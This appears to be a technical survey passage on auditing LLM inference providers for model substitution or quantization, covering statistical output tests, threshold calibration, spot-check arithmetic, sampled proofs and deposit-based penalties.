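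Long answers are almost never identical, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token. They repeatedly draw both samples from the reference model to see how large the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them can be by chance.

The test used 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power (the chance of flagging a service that really differs) was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling FP16 from full precision. It easily detected a replacement model from another family, but its power was only about 75% for some pairs of Llama models.

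Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services, accepting any that matched either the full-precision or the FP16 model, and flagged 11. Some of the flagged services differed from the reference as much as a different model would. Customers can also use the test to compare a service's answers with its earlier ones, which reveals changes in models whose weights they don't have.

The same distance works for other kinds of output. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to the tools an AI agent chooses. *One Token Is Enough* reduces answers to single tokens and identifies models by how often they give each reply to trivial questions.

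### Ranking each answer among reference answers

A dishonest provider could notice the same prompt arriving 10 times and use the right model for those requests. To avoid this, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary user prompts only once in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They generate 100 reference answers to each prompt on their own copy of the model.

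Each answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks under the reference model, where the most likely token at each position has rank 1, the next has rank 2 and so on. If the service's answer scores higher than 63 of the 100 reference answers, its percentile is 0.63. When the service's model and the reference model are the same, percentiles over many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the percentiles depart from an even spread.

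Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a cheaper model answered from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range.

| Cheaper model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

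A test that flagged 5% of services at random would score 0.05, so the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma were practically undetectable.

The rank-based test was less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test, which flagged one service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service only 21% of the time. They did not test the rank-based method against a provider that knows how the method works and reroutes the prompts most likely to expose it.

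### Honest services with different settings

Both tests assume that the verifier knows the service's settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, drops this assumption because honest providers use various temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeated words, often without documenting them. The paper recalibrated both tests to tolerate 16 to 19 such configurations, then replaced 10% of the answers with another model's. With 200 requests, both tests had zero power, though they might still detect a complete substitution.

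API-TAIL relies on the fact that a change of settings affects all the answers, while occasional substitution affects only some. It first measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, and an answer's surprise is the sum of its tokens' surprises. API-TAIL picks the temperature at which the batch's z scores add up to roughly zero, then counts the answers with z above 3. It flags the service if that count is higher than honest configurations normally produce.

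Across four combinations of model and request type, API-TAIL detected 10% substitution by the main substitute model with a power of 0.33, 0.69, 0.89 and 1.00. It flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But it had zero power against an older release of the same model served from its developer's own platform, compared with 0.69 when another company served that release. The paper counts services that use FP8 weights as honest, so API-TAIL isn't meant to detect that saving.

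### Why these tests can't judge one answer

A single answer gives one percentile or z score, and an honest answer can fall at any percentile. A verifier that rejects every answer above the 99th percentile would reject 1% of honest answers and accept most answers from a similar, cheaper model. Over 100 prompts, the small difference between the two models can produce a clear pattern in the scores.

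The test evaluates the answers only as a group, so it doesn't show which ones are false. If a service replaces 10% of its answers and the test flags it, an answer picked at random is still 90% likely to be genuine. A service could also send a few false answers and still pass.

The table compares the methods. All of them except Model Equality Testing need a copy of the model's weights for a full check.

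| Method | Access to the provider | What it checks | Provider's cost | Verifier's cost | What can pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Fingerprints | Largest activations | About 8 bytes per token | One replay | Text from another source; small changes in precision |
| Activation-DiFR | Fingerprints | Random mixtures of activations | Under 1 to about 30 bytes per token | One replay | Text from another source; wrong seed or temperature |
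| LOGIC | Log-probabilities | Their distribution at sampled positions | 25–31 bytes per token | 10 positions, plus processing the earlier text | Text from another source that the provider has replayed |
| VeriLLM | All activations passed between slices | Activations and predicted tokens | Several kilobytes per token per slice | About 1% of inference, as claimed | Forged text under random sampling without a known seed |
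| Model Equality Testing | Ordinary requests | Similarity of answers | None | About 250 requests and 250 reference answers | Occasional substitution; FP16 instead of FP32 |
| Rank-based Uniformity Test | Ordinary requests | Ranks of answers | None | 100 requests and 10,000 reference answers | Occasional substitution; most 8-bit weights |
| API-TAIL | Ordinary requests | Number of unusual answers | None | 200 requests (under $0.16) and 2–8 minutes on a GPU | Some older releases of the same model; FP8 weights |

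## Choosing thresholds and how many outputs to check

Every inexact check produces a score, such as an average margin or a distance between activations, and the verifier has to choose the score above which a provider fails. The verifier also has to decide how many outputs to check and what the penalty for failing is.

### Calibrating on honest runs

Verifiers usually set a threshold from the scores of honest runs. The verifier runs the model itself on every permitted combination of hardware and software, and scores the outputs the same way it will score the provider's. It then picks a false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest batches it is willing to flag. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of honest batches exceed. To measure how well the threshold detects violations, the verifier deliberately breaks the specification, for example by compressing the weights, and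 counts how many of the resulting batches exceed the threshold. Karvonen and colleagues fitted their detectors on half of their tokens and measured detection on the other half, because a threshold usually performs better on the data used to set it.

Each GPU type added to the honest pool can widen the range of honest scores. Suppose honest batches from one GPU rarely score above 0.02, and a fault raises the scores to about 0.03. The verifier catches the fault easily. If it then allows a second GPU whose honest batches score up to 0.05, the threshold has to rise to nearly 0.05, and the fault on the first GPU now passes. Similarly, Token-DiFR could no longer detect a small temperature change when the honest pool included both A100s and H200s.

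Separate thresholds for each GPU type would avoid the problem, but only if the verifier knows which type the provider used. Otherwise a dishonest provider could claim to have used the noisiest one. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a shortcut that needs no pool. The verifier makes a small change to one reference set-up, such as storing attention values in 8 bits, and flags only providers that differ from the reference by more than the changed set-up does. However, a provider can make the same change and pass.

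No threshold works well if honest and dishonest outputs get nearly the same scores. In *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks*, Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025) compared answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They tuned a similarity threshold on answers from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It classified 76.1% of the training comparisons and 76.5% of new ones correctly, so it was stable but wrong nearly a quarter of the time. This may be because similarity depends little on which model wrote the answers. In an earlier test in the same paper, pairs of answers from an 8-billion-parameter model had an average similarity of 0.565, and replacing one answer in each pair with one from a 1-billion-parameter model only lowered this to 0.557.

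### Counting false alarms

A verifier that checks 1,000 honest batches at a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise about ten false alarms. How much this matters depends on how common real faults are. If 10 batches in 1,000 are faulty and the verifier catches them all, about half of its 20 or so alarms are false. The verifier could test a second batch from each flagged provider. If false alarms occur independently, an honest provider would fail both tests only about once in 10,000 times, but a provider whose permitted hardware is unusually noisy would probably fail again.

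An average false alarm rate of 1% can hide a much higher rate for some honest providers. If one GPU type makes up a tenth of the pool and causes all the false alarms, its owners face a rate of 10%, while everyone else has none. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which checks random steps of a training run, therefore calculates the chance of a false alarm separately for each honest run.

It takes a lot of data to show that false alarms are very rare. If n independent honest runs produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs. Song found no false alarms in 249,384 honest blocks of a small model's computation, although blocks from the same run are not fully independent. Song derived the limits from the rules of rounding rather than from percentiles. The largest error from honest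 computation reached 99.4% of its limit, and Song did not test other hardware, where the margin might be different.

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) had only a few thousand honest requests, none of which caused a false alarm. They fitted a curve to the highest honest scores and estimated a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. This estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape well beyond the data.

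### Spot checks

A verifier doesn't have to check every output. If a fraction f of outputs is wrong, and a check catches a wrong output with probability d, then k random checks catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ.

With f = 1%, d = 1 and k = 300, this is about 95%. The total number of outputs doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a billion outputs as for a hundred thousand. Spot checks can therefore protect against systematic cheating with little checking, because a provider that wants to save a lot of money with a cheaper model has to use it often. They also help with misconfigured servers, which tend to repeat their mistakes.

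Spot checks are unlikely to catch a single altered output. If a provider changes one of a million answers, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take 950,000 checks. Someone who depends on one particular answer, such as a ruling on an insurance claim, has to check that answer.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, 300 checks on an honest provider have a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm, the same as the chance of catching the cheat above. A verifier that makes many checks therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate per check, or has to allow a few flags before it acts.

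IMMACULATE does both, for services that keep their weights secret. The provider sends a hash of its logits with every answer. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and reveals itself only after the answer arrives. The provider then has to prove how far its logits were from those of the full-precision model. In the experiments, this comparison ran in a secure enclave, a part of a processor meant to resist tampering even by the processor's owner. A request is flagged if the two sets of token probabilities differ by a lot at too many steps.

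To set the thresholds, Guo and colleagues required the check to catch 5% of answers from an 8-bit version of the model, and then chose the settings with the fewest false alarms. On new prompts, the check caught 1.3 to 10.3% of 8-bit answers and 42 to 99% of answers from a smaller model.

Even a detection rate of 1% can be enough. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, fd is 0.1%, and about 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The auditor allows up to three flags in a day's 3,000 checks to keep the chance of rejecting an honest provider below 1 in 10 million. This lowers the daily chance of catching the cheating provider to about 35%, but its chance of avoiding detection for ten days is still only about 1%.

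Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original request, so 3,000 proofs take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million requests. For a service that answers a billion requests a day, that is less than 0.3% of the daily total.

### Sampling parts of one answer

The verifier can also check random parts of a single computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts. The provider commits to the values that pass between them, then gives cryptographic proofs for the first part, the last part and three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 is wrong, the chance of checking it is 3/161, or 1.9%. Checking 20 random parts instead of three raises this to 12.4%. If eight of the 161 are wrong, 20 checks find at least one 66.3% of the time.

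The verifier must choose the sample after the provider has committed. If the sample depends only on a hash of the provider's commitments, a dishonest provider can alter a value, see which parts the hash selects, and try again until the sample misses the alteration. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore recommend a fresh random number from the verifier or a public source, and a rule allowing only one commitment per request.

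### SPEX

SPEX, the sampling protocol from Dallachiesa and colleagues, can check the steps of a computation and its final result. The provider returns the result with a record of the intermediate results, stored in a Bloom filter, which is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, the provider sets a few bits to 1 at positions that depend on the item's hash. To look up an item, the verifier checks whether the bits at its positions are all 1. Stored items always pass, and other items occasionally pass because the provider has already set all their bits to 1 while storing other items.

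In the paper's example, a program adds up the first ten prime numbers and gets 129. The verifier picks a fraction δ of the ten primes at random, recomputes them and looks them up in the filter. If any is missing, the provider fails. The verifier also looks up random hashes, because a provider could otherwise pass every test by setting every bit in the filter to 1.

This catches a provider that skips some of the work, but not one that computes all ten primes correctly and then reports a total of 130. To deter that, the verifier reruns the whole task with probability δ and compares the totals. In either case, the verifier does about δ times as much work as the provider. Dallachiesa and colleagues call δ a confidence level, but when δ is 0.5, a provider that lies about one total goes undetected half the time.

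SPEX handles results that vary slightly by hashing a range of rounded values. With a tolerance of 0.01, the value 0.503 becomes the range from 0.493 to 0.513. Rounding down to whole hundredths gives 49, 50 and 51, and the provider stores a hash of each. A verifier that gets 0.512 computes hashes of 50, 51 and 52, and finds a match. Two values within the tolerance always share at least one hash, so this step never rejects an honest result within the tolerance. But values further apart can also share one, so in this example the method can accept differences of almost 0.03, three times the stated tolerance.

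For texts, SPEX measures the distance from the text's embedding to each of a set of reference points. For each pair of points, it hashes which one is nearer. Texts with similar meanings should share most of these hashes. Dallachiesa and colleagues recommend basing the numerical tolerance on how the values are distributed, but they report no false-alarm or detection rates for either method.

### Deterrence by penalty

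A provider that stands to lose a deposit may stay honest even if the verifier checks few outputs. *EigenAI*, whose deterministic engine makes the check itself exact, gives a simple condition for this. Let p be the chance of being caught, G the gain from cheating and S the penalty. A provider that gets away with cheating gains G, and one that doesn't loses S. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − p)G − pS < 0.

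Rearranging gives G < p(G + S), so

p > G / (G + S).

If G is 100 and S is 900, p has to be above 10%. A figure caption in *EigenAI* gives the threshold as G/S, which is 11.1% here. That formula would be right if the provider kept its gain even when caught, for example because the customer had already paid.

The chance of being caught, p, also depends on how reliably the check detects wrong outputs. If it catches only 5% of them, p can't exceed 5% even if the verifier checks every output. Deterring a gain of 100 would then take a penalty above 1,900.

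False alarms penalize honest providers. With a penalty of 900, checks on 10% of outputs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest provider loses 900 about once in every 1,000 outputs, or 0.9 per output on average. If it earns less than that per output, it is better off leaving. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest providers can lose their deposits too. In the example with 5% detection, a false-alarm rate of 1% raises the necessary penalty from 1,900 to 2,375.

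This is one reason why many networks take only part of a deposit at a time. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that partial penalties deter less when a provider cheats repeatedly. Suppose the deposit is 1,000, the penalty is 20% of whatever remains, the chance of being caught is 10% and each act of cheating earns 20, which the provider keeps even if caught. The expected penalty is 20, so cheating breaks even at first. After one penalty, the deposit is 800 and the expected penalty is 16, so cheating is profitable, and the profit grows with each further penalty.

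To make constant cheating unprofitable, the expected first penalty has to be at least

1 + δcα / (1 − δ)

times the gain. Here c is the chance of a check, α is the share of the deposit taken and δ is now the chance that the provider stays in the network for another day. With c = 1%, α = 20% and δ = 95%, the factor is only 1.04. With δ = 99.9%, it is about 3, so the problem is much worse with providers that expect to stay for years.

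Taking the whole deposit would solve this, but a single false alarm could then ruin an honest provider. Shang and colleagues instead propose checking more often after suspicious results, taking a larger share of the deposit from providers with bad records, and holding deposits for a while after a provider asks to withdraw. In their simulations, these measures cut the profit from cheating by 31 to 54%.

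### Providers that aim at the threshold

A provider that knows the tolerance can cheat within it, so a verifier has to test its thresholds against adversaries that adapt to the check. Alimoğlu (2026) did this in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, for a language model that answers factual questions without a shared seed. The verifier reruns each question several times and measures the distance in meaning between the provider's answer and each rerun. It accepts the answer if the median distance is below a threshold.

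Calibration gave a threshold of 0.608. On new questions, this threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But 27 of the provider's 29 confident false answers to the right question passed, even with five reruns. One false answer swapped the order and dates of two Civil War battles and was only 0.115 from a correct rerun.

Extra reruns didn't help because they only gave a more precise measurement of a distance that was already below the threshold. The threshold was too loose for most questions because it had to allow for the noisiest ones. Honest reruns were typically only 0.088 apart.

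Alimoğlu then tried a separate threshold for each question, equal to the average distance between the reruns plus one standard deviation. With five reruns, this caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of 15 honest ones. With three reruns, it rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers.

The adaptive attacker knew this rule. For each question, it did five runs to estimate the threshold, wrote four false answers and submitted the one closest to those runs. The new rule caught it on 11 of 15 questions, while the fixed threshold caught it on none. The attacker couldn't know the exact threshold because the verifier did its reruns only after the attacker had committed to an answer. But on five questions, the attacker could tell from its own runs that it would be caught. If it had answered those honestly, the rule would have caught 6 of the remaining 10 false answers.
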